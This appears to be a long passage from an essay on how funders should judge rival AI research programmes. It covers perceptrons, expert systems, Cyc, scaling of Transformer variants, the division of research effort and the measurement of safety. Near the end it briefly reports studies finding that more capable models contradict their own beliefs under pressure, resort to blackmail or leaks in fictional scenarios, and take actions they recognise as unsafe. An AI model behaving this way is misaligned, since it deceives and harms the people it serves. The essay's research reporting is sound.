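No detector covers both ends, so the total with both changes is *s* + *a* + *b*. Adding the last two inequalities gives 2*s* + *a* + *b* > 0, so *s* + *a* + *b* is greater than −*s*, which is positive. The perceptron therefore wrongly outputs "connected", and no choice of weights can prevent this.

The proof covers machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Researchers already knew that networks with more layers could make such distinctions, but they had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to more layers was "sterile", and they called settling the question an important problem. Many readers nevertheless concluded that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing. *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis*, a set of university course notes, describes this as the most consequential misinterpretation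 in the history of AI.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether a complicated figure is connected either. He added that Rosenblatt's group had regarded the single-layer machine only as a "temporary handhold".

### How the controversy closed

Olazaran interviewed many of the participants and found that the field was in crisis several years before the book came out. A group at the Stanford Research Institute left neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966. Bernard Widrow, who led another early project, had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. Rosenblatt, who died in 1971, had continued, but Marvin Denicoff of the US Office of Naval Research recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. Denicoff's office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could offer millions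 and backed symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules.

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. A funder should give such evidence little weight, because an unfunded approach rarely develops into a competitor. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the accepted reading of *Perceptrons* to the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy.

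In his thesis he goes further and denies that Minsky and Papert's case was intrinsically more rational than their opponents'. That seems too strong, since they had a proof and their opponents had no working method for training deeper networks. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time, so refusing to pay for one was reasonable. The mistake was to neglect the cheap work as well, especially research on how to train several layers, because a working method was the result most likely to change the verdict.

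### The revival before 2012

A few people, such as Stephen Grossberg, kept working on neural networks through the 1970s. Researchers invented backpropagation more than once from the 1960s onwards. This procedure, which calculates how each weight affects the loss, became widely known in 1986. Three years later, Yann LeCun used it to train a network that read handwritten digits. Interest faded again in the 1990s, but LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber were among those who carried on.

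Their evidence improved when they began training on GPUs in the 2000s. Schmidhuber's Swiss team won four image contests, on tasks as different as reading Chinese handwriting and recognising traffic signs. By Dotan and Milli's dates, the last win came ten days before the ImageNet result of September 2012. Speech recognition had also improved by then. Earlier that year, Google had trained a network on unlabelled stills from videos, and one of its units learned to respond to cats' faces, though nobody had trained it to do so.

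The case for neural networks was already good before AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest. AlexNet won on a much larger test, by a margin too wide to dismiss as luck. By 2014 nearly every entry in the contest was a neural network. The winning team had trained AlexNet on two gaming GPUs in about six days, so a sceptical laboratory could have run the same test cheaply.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

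An expert system is a program built from if–then rules that its developers write after questioning specialists. Early systems performed well. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 test, specialists who did not know who had written each treatment plan rated 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the Stanford medical faculty. XCON chose the parts for customers' computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders with at least 95% accuracy.

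XCON also shows how growth can stop paying. Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported in 1987 that it had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is 3,100 changes a year, or about 12 per working day, just to keep up with new products. In a simple model, a team can write or revise *w* rules a year, and a fraction *d* of the existing rules needs revision each year. The system stops growing when revisions take up all the team's time:

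*N* = *w*/*d*.

With *w* = 3,100 and *d* = 0.5, the limit is 6,200 rules. To double the size of the system, Digital would have to double the team permanently. XCON was still worth its cost. Its success was misleading only to people who expected a larger collection of such rules to become generally intelligent.

Japan's government made a much bigger bet in 1982. Its Fifth Generation project set out to build parallel computers for logical reasoning, which would draw on large stores of knowledge and converse with their users. According to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993), the project cost ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, over ten years and employed around 100 young engineers.

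The project did produce working machines and software. Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both, and for the large gains from parallel processing. But an American scientist told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the number of processors had fallen from the promised 1,000 to 64. Later prototypes had several hundred, but by then ordinary computers were fast enough to make special ones hard to justify. More processors could also only speed up reasoning, not supply the knowledge it needed. In a 1992 New York Times story reproduced by San José State University, the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, acknowledged criticism that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

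### Cyc

Douglas Lenat wanted to supply that knowledge by hand. In 1984 he began Cyc at a Texas research consortium that American companies had formed partly in response to the Japanese project. He had noticed that expert systems gave absurd answers outside their subject. A program for skin diseases, given the details of a rusty car, might diagnose measles. Cyc's staff would write down the common sense that such programs lacked.

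In an early demonstration, Cyc was asked for a picture of a happy person and found one with a caption about a man watching his daughter take her first steps. Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules, and he expected that during the 1990s it would know enough to learn most of the rest by reading. By 2017 it contained about 24.5 million rules and assertions and had taken more than 1,000 person-years of work. It found some commercial uses, but it never became the general reader Lenat had forecast.

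It is hard to say when added effort stopped improving Cyc, because its builders mostly reported its size, which measures what they put in. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus noted in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what the system could do. The best warning was the missed forecast that Cyc would learn by reading. If Cyc had been approaching that point, each new fact should have taken less human time to add than the one before, and a funder could have checked that every year.

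Both cases fit Sutton's bitter lesson, but he wrote it in 2019, when he knew how they had ended.

### How often a small-scale advantage survives

Laboratories constantly propose changes to the Transformer, so researchers can test many of them under the same conditions. These changes are much smaller than a new paradigm, but testing them gives real error rates for the signals.

Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer in models of about 223 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were usually minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase the team used for its tests. To rule out faulty copies, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions, and all six who replied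 found them correct. By a later count, about five of the 40 or more changes were useful.

That study used only one size of model. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared the ordinary Transformer with about ten other designs at up to five sizes. At the "small" size, four of them beat it on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The table shows how many points each was ahead or behind as the models grew. The column headings give the size of the ordinary Transformer.

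| Design | 60 million | 223 million | 738 million | 2.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer, found by automated search | +0.9 | −3.5 | −1.2 | −3.2 |
| Switch, which uses only part of the network for each token | +2.7 | +0.1 | −2.5 | −6.3 |
| Mixture of softmaxes, which changes how the model calculates its final probabilities | +1.8 | −0.1 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| Gated linear units, a change inside each layer | +2.1 | +0.5 | −4.0 | +1.4 |

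Only one of the four was still ahead at the largest size, and another was nearly level. The swings in the last row suggest that chance explains some of these differences. Tay and colleagues also warn that they scaled up the largest Switch model badly. Similar designs later became common in very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, so dropping Switch because of this table would have been a false dismissal.

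Lower loss again did not always mean better skill. When the team enlarged the MLP-Mixer, which lacks the Transformer's usual way of relating words to each other, its loss improved from 1.90 to 1.61, but its average score on the GLUE language tests dropped from 64.4 to 57.3.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the role of chance more carefully. They trained the same unmodified model three times with different random seeds, and its average score on 12 tests ranged from 48.2% to 48.5%. They then tried 19 changes at 1.2 billion parameters, and six seemed to beat the unmodified model. But if 19 useless changes each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. Only two of the six remained convincing after a correction for this, and all three attempts to train a 3-billion-parameter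 model with one of those two changes failed.

The other five apparent improvements were still ahead at 3 billion. But Zhao and colleagues compared them all with a single run of the unmodified model, so an unlucky run would have made every one look better than it was.

Small-scale advantages survived in five of six cases when models grew 2.5-fold, but in only one of four when they grew nearly 50-fold. The samples are tiny and the tests differ, but it makes sense that a win at one size would be decent evidence about the next size up and weak evidence about a model 50 times larger.

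### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that ideas often win because they fit the available hardware and software, so neural networks may have won because they suited the machines and not because they were the better idea. Ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s worked through instructions largely in sequence and fetched data through a narrow channel, whereas neural networks need vast numbers of simple multiplications at once. GPUs, which engineers had designed for graphics, happened to do this well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

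Hooker thinks specialised AI chips are making it harder to pursue unconventional research ideas. Her example is capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision that runs fairly well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so few people will build one for an unproven idea.

One reply is that fit with available hardware is a legitimate signal, because a method that runs badly on every machine one can buy is not scalable for now. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that good fit can speed up progress by concentrating effort on what is immediately tractable. A LessWrong commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that special hardware for neural networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon decades earlier. If so, Rosenblatt's successors faced a hardware obstacle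 as well as prejudice.

Hardware fit is good evidence about what a laboratory can build in the next two years, but weak evidence about what will win in twenty. Expert systems had it too, and they were a false alarm. Hooker points out that the programming languages LISP and Prolog suited the logic of expert systems, and Japan built whole machines around it.

An appraiser can separate a method's merit from its fit with current hardware by comparing methods per operation as well as per dollar. Suppose a new method needs a third as many operations as its rival, but each operation takes ten times as long on a GPU. The new method costs 3.3 times as much as its rival today, but would cost a third as much on a chip that suited it. That potential saving could justify a small team, but not a large training run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) similarly recommends that researchers develop algorithms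 for new kinds of hardware before the machines are widely available.

### Which signals survive

The table applies the signals from the three bets to these cases. Because the cases are a handful of famous mistakes, judged roughly and with hindsight, they can show that a signal is weak but are not enough to estimate its error rate.

| Signal | Neural networks, 1969 | Neural networks, mid-2012 | Expert systems, about 1985 | Cyc, about 1990 |
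|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth gains | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown: few outside tests |
| Supply of the main input | No: too little compute | Yes: images and GPUs | No: experts' time | No: staff time |
| An objective that keeps working | No: no way to train several layers | Yes: fewer errors on labelled images | No: people choose each rule | No: people choose each fact |
| Transfer of what was learned | No | Little yet | No | Promised, but little shown |
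| Unplanned abilities | No | Yes: the cat unit | No | Few |
| Cheap next test | Yes | Yes | Yes for one system, no for the Fifth Generation | No |

Smooth gains are the weakest signal, because expert systems, a dead end, showed them too. They are still necessary for a forecast, but their likelihood ratio should be closer to 1.8 than to the 3 used in the earlier worked example.

The supply of inputs and a lasting objective fit the past cases better. Both were present in 2012 and missing in the two false alarms. They were also missing in 1969, so their absence shows only that an approach can't grow yet. Lakatos warned that a programme that lags badly can recover, so a funder should ask what would have to change and whether anyone is working on it.

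Transfer holds up as a signal only in its strict sense. Stanford researchers removed MYCIN's medical rules and reused the empty program to diagnose lung disease, but someone had to write all the new rules. As with the game-playing programs, only the method carried over. But requiring strict transfer would have been too demanding in mid-2012, when there was little evidence of it for neural networks.

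Unplanned abilities separate these cases best, although they are also the easiest signal to find in hindsight. When the next test is cheap, a funder can find out whether an approach works without spending much, but the low cost is not evidence that it will work.

With smooth gains removed from the scorecard, language still leads games by four points in mid-2019, 9 to 5. If only transfer and unplanned abilities count, language leads 4 to 1. At the end of 2017, it leads 2 to 1 on those two rows, and both of its points come mainly from the sentiment neuron.

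## Dividing effort and deciding when to stop

Even a reliable ranking of approaches doesn't settle how many people should work on each. A funder in mid-2019 could have ranked language first without concluding that every researcher should move to it.

### Why a field should hedge when its members would not

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes a hypothetical community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and all agree that any one chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays. Each therefore chooses X-rays, and if that method fails on this molecule, the whole community fails. Each chemist's choice is sensible, but the community would have a better chance if a few built models.

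Suppose a field has ten researchers and two programmes, A and B, and at most one programme can succeed. If *n* people work on a programme, its probability of success is 0.7(1 − e^(−0.3*n*)) for A and 0.3(1 − e^(−0.3*n*)) for B. Kitcher used curves of this shape, in which the first few people help most. A's chance never exceeds 70% and B's never exceeds 30%, however many people join. Since both can't succeed, the field's chance of success is the sum of A's and B's chances.

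| People on A | People on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.665 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.653 | 0.078 | 0.731 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.614 | 0.178 | 0.792 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.584 | 0.210 | 0.794 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.544 | 0.233 | 0.777 |

The tenth researcher on A raises its chance by only 1.2 percentage points, while the first on B adds 7.8. The best split is the one at which another person would add equally to either programme. If *N* is the number of people, *k* the rate in the exponent, and *a* and *b* the two maximum chances, the number on A should be

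*n* = (*kN* + ln(*a*/*b*)) / 2*k*.

Here that is 6.4, so six people should work on A and four on B.

Dividing researchers between A and B has no advantage if the field is very small or B is nearly hopeless. With three researchers, all should work on A. With ten researchers and maximum chances that add up to 100%, all should work on A only if B's maximum chance is below about 6%.

The best split also depends on the assumption that only one programme can succeed. If their chances were independent, some of B's successes would duplicate A's. The best split would then be eight and two, with a 68.6% chance of success, only two percentage points better than putting everyone on A.

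### Rewards for being first

Kitcher suggested that ambition could bring a field closer to the best split. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone on the successful programme is equally likely to be the discoverer. With all ten researchers on A, each has a 6.7% chance of the prize. Someone who moves alone to B has a 7.8% chance, so one person moves. A second person would have a 6.8% chance on B but has 7.3% by staying on A, so the split settles at nine on A and one on B. The field's chance of success rises to 73.1%, which achieves about half the possible gain.

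Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, made a similar case for giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He argued that this rule allocates effort efficiently when a second success brings society little extra benefit, though it seems harsh on a team that finishes a week later. He compared it with a scheme he called Marge, which rewards people for what they add to their own programme's chance of success.

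In the worked example, the Marge reward scheme produces a six–four split between the two programmes, which is ideal when only one can succeed. When both can succeed, an eight–two split would be better, but Marge still produces six–four because it fully rewards successes that duplicate the other programme's. Rewarding only the first success draws more people to the stronger programme.

Both schemes require people to know how many others are working on each programme and how much another person would add. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) tested what happens without that knowledge. It simulated 500 scientists, rewarded under the Marge scheme, who chose between an easy and a hard project with the same reward and maximum chance of success. When each scientist could see the choices of only about 37% of the others, a majority chose the easy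 project, a severe misallocation. Below about 13%, nobody chose the hard one. A scientist who sees few colleagues on a project overestimates how much one more would help. In groups of this size, disagreement about how easy the projects were did less damage, misplacing between 1% and 12% of the scientists.

Muldoon and Weisberg also doubt that a research programme has an objective chance of success, such as 30%. For example, chemistry based on phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning things, could never have succeeded. On their view, the curves in the example can only represent someone's opinion. They can still be useful, but a funder should check whether the best split changes much under other reasonable opinions.

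There are few enough AI laboratories that they can watch each other closely, but they keep some projects secret. For example, anyone counting rival language projects in early 2021 would have missed Gopher, which DeepMind had not yet announced.

Credit also doesn't always go to whoever was first. James Sakoda published a checkerboard model of segregation before Thomas Schelling did, yet social scientists call it the Schelling model. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) argues that well-connected scientists can collect the credit when several people make the same discovery, and that this can shift the division of effort away from the best one. A little-known researcher who expects to lose the credit has less reason to take a risk on B. A funder who wants people to work on B should therefore pay them directly instead of relying on competition for prizes.

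### When fast communication ends a search too early

In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between an established method that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. The scientists don't know whether the new method is slightly better or slightly worse. Each uses whichever method currently seems better and shares the results with neighbours in a network. Only people who try the new method produce evidence about it, so if unlucky early results lead everyone to drop it, nobody will discover the mistake.

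Zollman compared groups of ten scientists who all shared results with each other to groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist shared with two neighbours. Weisberg's *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010) reports that when the fully connected groups reached the truth, they did so about five times as fast as the rings. But the rings were right more often, 97% of the time versus 89% in one replication.

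Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in the stomach, largely because it used an unsuitable stain. Most researchers then abandoned the correct idea that ulcers had a bacterial cause for about two decades. However, a later analysis of the research literature disputes that this case shows harm from too much communication.

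*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with other settings and found a benefit from sparse communication only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and a tiny difference between the methods. A short calculation shows why the size of the difference matters. If a method works 50.1% of the time, about 46% of batches of 1,000 trials will show it succeeding less than half the time. If it works 55% of the time, fewer than one batch in a thousand will. When the evidence is that clear, restricting communication only slows researchers down.

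In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that diversity helps only with difficult problems and that preserving it delays agreement. He describes exploration as a public good that individuals may do too little of, because the explorer bears the burden while the whole group benefits. Secrecy could remedy this, but it has serious drawbacks. A funder can instead publish every result and pay a few people to continue with the unpopular method for a fixed period.

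### When concentration is better

The argument for hedging depends on small teams being useful. Suppose a team below some minimum size achieves nothing, while larger teams follow the same curves. If the minimum is four, a six-four split is still best. If it is five, a five-five split gives 77.7%. But if it is six, only one programme can reach the minimum, and putting all ten people on A gives 66.5%, compared with 58.4% for a six-four split.

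Kitcher considered a smoother version, in which progress is slow until a team approaches a critical mass. If each programme needs ten people to reach its maximum chance, the chance with *n* people is that maximum multiplied by

3*n*²/100 − 2*n*³/1,000.

Putting all ten people on A then gives 70%, while splitting them six and four between A and B gives 56%. In such cases nobody gains by moving to B alone, even if B would do well with a full team. Kitcher proposed that the head of a laboratory move a whole group at once.

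Large AI experiments often have a minimum useful size. If two research programmes each need 5,000 GPUs for a test and their laboratory has 6,000, dividing the GPUs equally means that neither can run its test. A smaller run that fails may show nothing about the approach, because supporters can reasonably blame the run's size.

Even when an experiment can run on fewer machines, running experiments one at a time may be better than splitting the cluster between them. Suppose two experiments would each take three months on the whole cluster. If they share it equally, both finish after six months. If they run one at a time, the first finishes after three months and the second still finishes after six, and the first result may show that the second experiment is unnecessary.

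A field can also stay diverse when each laboratory concentrates on one programme, as long as they don't all choose the same one. A public funder should therefore look at what the whole field is doing, while a company has to consider whether it can afford to run even one programme properly.

### Writing a stopping rule

People who have spent two years on a programme will usually find reasons to give it a third. A stopping rule makes this harder, because the team and its funder agree beforehand what would change their minds. In an invented case, four people are developing a new training method for robots, and the established method completes 25 of 100 test tasks. Their rule might be:

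- **Prediction:** the new method will complete at least 40 of 100 tasks that nobody used in training or tuning.
- **Budget:** four salaries and 50,000 GPU-hours.
- **Date:** 30 June.
- **Change in allocation:** at 40 or more, two people join the team. At 25 or fewer, three leave. Anything in between earns one extension of three months, with a new prediction.

Using more tasks makes the method less likely to pass by luck. If its true success rate is 30% and the pass mark is 40%, it has about a 2% chance of passing with 100 tasks and a 35% chance with ten. The rule should also cover when the team may repeat a test, for instance because a robot broke.

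The stopping rule should ignore money already spent but allow for projects that do good without reaching their goal. Dellsén's *Promoting Scientific Progress* distinguishes making progress from promoting it, which roughly means increasing the progress one can expect. A robotics team that misses its target but builds a much better simulator may have promoted progress. The funder should then consider paying for the simulator under a separate rule, but should not use it to justify continuing the original project.

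### Closing a programme or keeping a small team

A funder who stops a programme completely saves the most money now but loses people who know how the system works and why earlier attempts failed. Keeping one or two of them is insurance in case the programme needs to restart. If they cost $1 million a year and would save $10 million in a restart, including the value of starting sooner, keeping them pays for itself when the chance of needing a restart is above 10% a year.

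The small team kept on after a programme is paused has a different job from the original team. It should keep the code and tests usable, repeat the cheap tests when better components appear, and watch for the input the programme was missing, which for robotics turned out to be pretrained models. If a programme needs forty people to succeed, the fact that two people couldn't make it work isn't evidence against it. The funder should decide in advance which result would trigger a restart, or the small team may continue for years without anyone reviewing its work.

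### Text models and world models in 2026

OpenAI recently decided to concentrate its effort by ending its video product, Sora. Greg Brockman told Big Technology that the company didn't have enough compute even for its two main priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Sora was on a different technical branch from the GPT models, and he thought maintaining both would be very hard. OpenAI kept image generation because it was built on GPT. Brockman compared unfocused research to adding arrows that point in random directions, which sum to zero.

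When asked whether OpenAI might miss something by doing this, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes". The company kept some protection against that risk by continuing the research behind Sora for use in robotics.

Yann LeCun, who trained the digit-reading network of 1989, makes the best-known case for another approach. He left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which develops world models. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action, so a system can test actions in the model before taking one. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, also argues that AI needs a better grasp of physical space, and her company World Labs builds models that generate 3D worlds.

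LeCun's argument rests partly on how much data a child takes in by seeing. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received roughly two million bytes a second through the eyes, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much data as the 30 trillion tokens of text used to train a large language model. He concludes that text leaves out much of what a child learns from seeing.

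He also argued that a model that writes one token at a time will drift into error. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, the chance that a 10,000-token answer is correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000. But this assumes a model can't notice and correct its mistakes, as current reasoning models often do. That is one reason they can produce long, correct proofs.

Another of LeCun's forecasts failed. In 2022 he said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 chatbots were answering questions like this correctly.

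The evidence for his own approach is more encouraging. In June 2025 his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting abstract summaries of missing parts instead of every pixel. After further training on only 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide robot arms to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65% to 80% of the time. The tasks were simple, but Google's 2018 grasping project had needed about 800 robot-hours.

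LeCun has long criticised systems that try to understand the world by generating pixels, so the end of Sora is weak evidence against his version of world models.

| Forecast | Due | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman: much better text models | End of 2026 | No large improvement |
| Brockman: text models lead to AGI | No date | Hard to say without a date and a definition |
| Sam Altman, October 2025: a fully automated AI researcher at OpenAI | March 2028 | People still have to direct the research |
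| LeCun, January 2025: nobody sensible will use present-style language models as the central part of an AI system | January 2030 | Leading systems still depend on them |

OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 show that Brockman's first forecast has come true, but this does little to settle the dispute, because a supporter of world models could also have expected text models to improve. Altman and LeCun could both be right if OpenAI automates its research by 2028 and the automated researchers then replace language models with something else. Mixed systems will make the result harder to judge. Brockman includes speech and images in the GPT branch, and many robots already use models pretrained on both text and pictures.

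A fairer test would give both approaches the same robot data and compute, then compare them on unfamiliar physical tasks by the end of 2027. If world models did clearly better, text-focused labs would have a reason to move a whole team to them. If world models did no better, their funders should ask for a new prediction before paying for a much larger run.

Until then, OpenAI's concentration is defensible for a company short of compute but would be a poor plan for the whole field. V-JEPA 2 has only about 1.2 billion parameters, so a useful experiment with world models doesn't yet require a leading lab's budget. Because so many people already work on text models, a public funder would probably gain more by paying for another capable world-model team.

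## Choosing a measure of progress in alignment research

Text models and world models can attempt the same robot tasks, and supporters of both could accept the number of successes as a measure. A Dota program wins or loses within an hour, and anyone with a language model can compute its loss on new text in minutes. These measures were easy to obtain, and researchers agreed on them. Alignment research has no such measure. The equivalent test would be to give a very capable system real power and see whether it misuses that power, which nobody can do safely.

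Researchers rely on proxy measures, which can fail to track what they care about. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% test only already defined risks and that 79% reduce safety to a pass rate.

A pass rate can be a poor measure of actual exposure to harm. In one paper's example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, 0.05% of queries concerned self-harm and 5.93% concerned sexual content. Multiplying each topic's share of queries by the fraction the model doesn't refuse gives about one unrefused query in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, but its formula gives this one.) The refusal rates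 differ by 13 percentage points, while exposure differs about 800-fold. Neither measure accounts for how much damage an answer would do.

### Plotting a method against the model it supervises

Capability researchers usually plot performance against compute. For an alignment method, the capability of the supervised model is a more useful horizontal axis, because the method has to keep working on models stronger than the ones its developers tested. In this invented example, a team tries one method on three models.

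| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per 1,000 tasks, without the method | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful actions per 1,000 tasks, with the method | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Share of harmful actions removed | 90% | 75% | 40% |

If the team publishes only the second row, readers see three safety scores above 99%. If the team compares the small model without the method to the large model with it, harmful actions fall from 40 to 6, but the larger model alone accounts for 30 of the 34 fewer actions. The last row is the one to extrapolate, and it is falling fast. If the trends in the first two rows continue, the next model will do more harm with the method than without it.

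Putting capability on one axis assumes that it is one thing. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes researchers who treat capability as one thing from those who see many abilities with no common scale. The first group tends to look for a single solution to alignment, and the second for a different one in each setting. An appraiser can avoid taking sides by also plotting the method against the ability most likely to defeat it, such as a model's skill at recognising that it is being tested.

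### Safetywashing

In 2024, researchers led from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, checked how many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, took 26 chat models of the time and their scores on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted sum that varied most between models:

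capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here *z* is a model's standardised result on a test and *w* is that test's weight. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. This statistic compares only the order of the models. With *n* models, and *d* the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

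ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1).

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and the Spearman correlation (ρ) is 0.8, or 80%. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
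|---|---|---|
| Answering questions on long texts | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Refusing harmful requests disguised by human-written prompts | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous questions | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
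| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. QuALITY was among them, although researchers had used it in experiments on scalable oversight (methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger systems). Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

A high correlation makes a benchmark a poor test of a safety method because a developer can raise the score just by training a bigger model. It also suggests that the problem will shrink without help from safety researchers, who could work on something else.

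A better formula can sometimes separate calibration from accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.24. One that reports 95% and is right 99% of the time is slightly miscalibrated but scores 0.0115, because the score also depends on accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

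Comparing the same model with and without a method also removes most of the problem. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that a rule requiring it will last, since earlier researchers proposed similar controls and later work dropped them. That is a reason for funders to demand the comparison rather than abandon every correlated benchmark.

A low correlation proves little by itself, since random scores would have one too. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond 40%, positive or negative, about 4% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because models from the same family are not independent. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the strong correlations in the table, but the two around −35% could easily be noise.

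### Can greater capability make a system safer?

Defenders of safety benchmarks that correlate with capability can reply that greater capability makes systems safer in some ways. A model that interprets instructions more accurately makes fewer accidental mistakes, and one with more medical knowledge gives fewer dangerous answers. Ren and colleagues agree that these properties improve with capability, but deny that overall risk must fall, because a more capable model also has more knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

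Both can be right, since risk depends on how bad failures are as well as how often they happen. Suppose a new model makes half as many serious mistakes, so its users trust it with work where each mistake does five times as much harm. Expected harm then rises to 2.5 times its previous level. The lower mistake rate is still a benefit, but a funder of safety research gains little by paying for an improvement that developers will pursue anyway.

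### What later studies found

Later work mostly supports the warning and adds further problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Capability tests with the same label ranked models similarly, but tests labelled "refusal" or "bias" often disagreed, with some correlations near or below zero. Tests that used another language model as judge resembled each other more than tests of the same concept did. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases, correlated more strongly with reasoning than with other bias tests. Desai and colleagues caution that "bias" may cover several separate things, in which case disagreement needn't mean the tests are bad.

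Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined tests for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?* In one test, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" finds every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time. The main score, F1, combines those two figures into 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models, all of which did distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

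The same study shows how small samples can mislead. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between two safety tests across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

As models become more capable, they often score worse on tests of what they do, as opposed to what they know. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures accuracy separately from honesty, which it tests by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Wang and colleagues found that more knowledgeable models completed more tasks but did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports similar preliminary evidence from several other tests, and finds that agents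 often take actions they recognise as unsafe.

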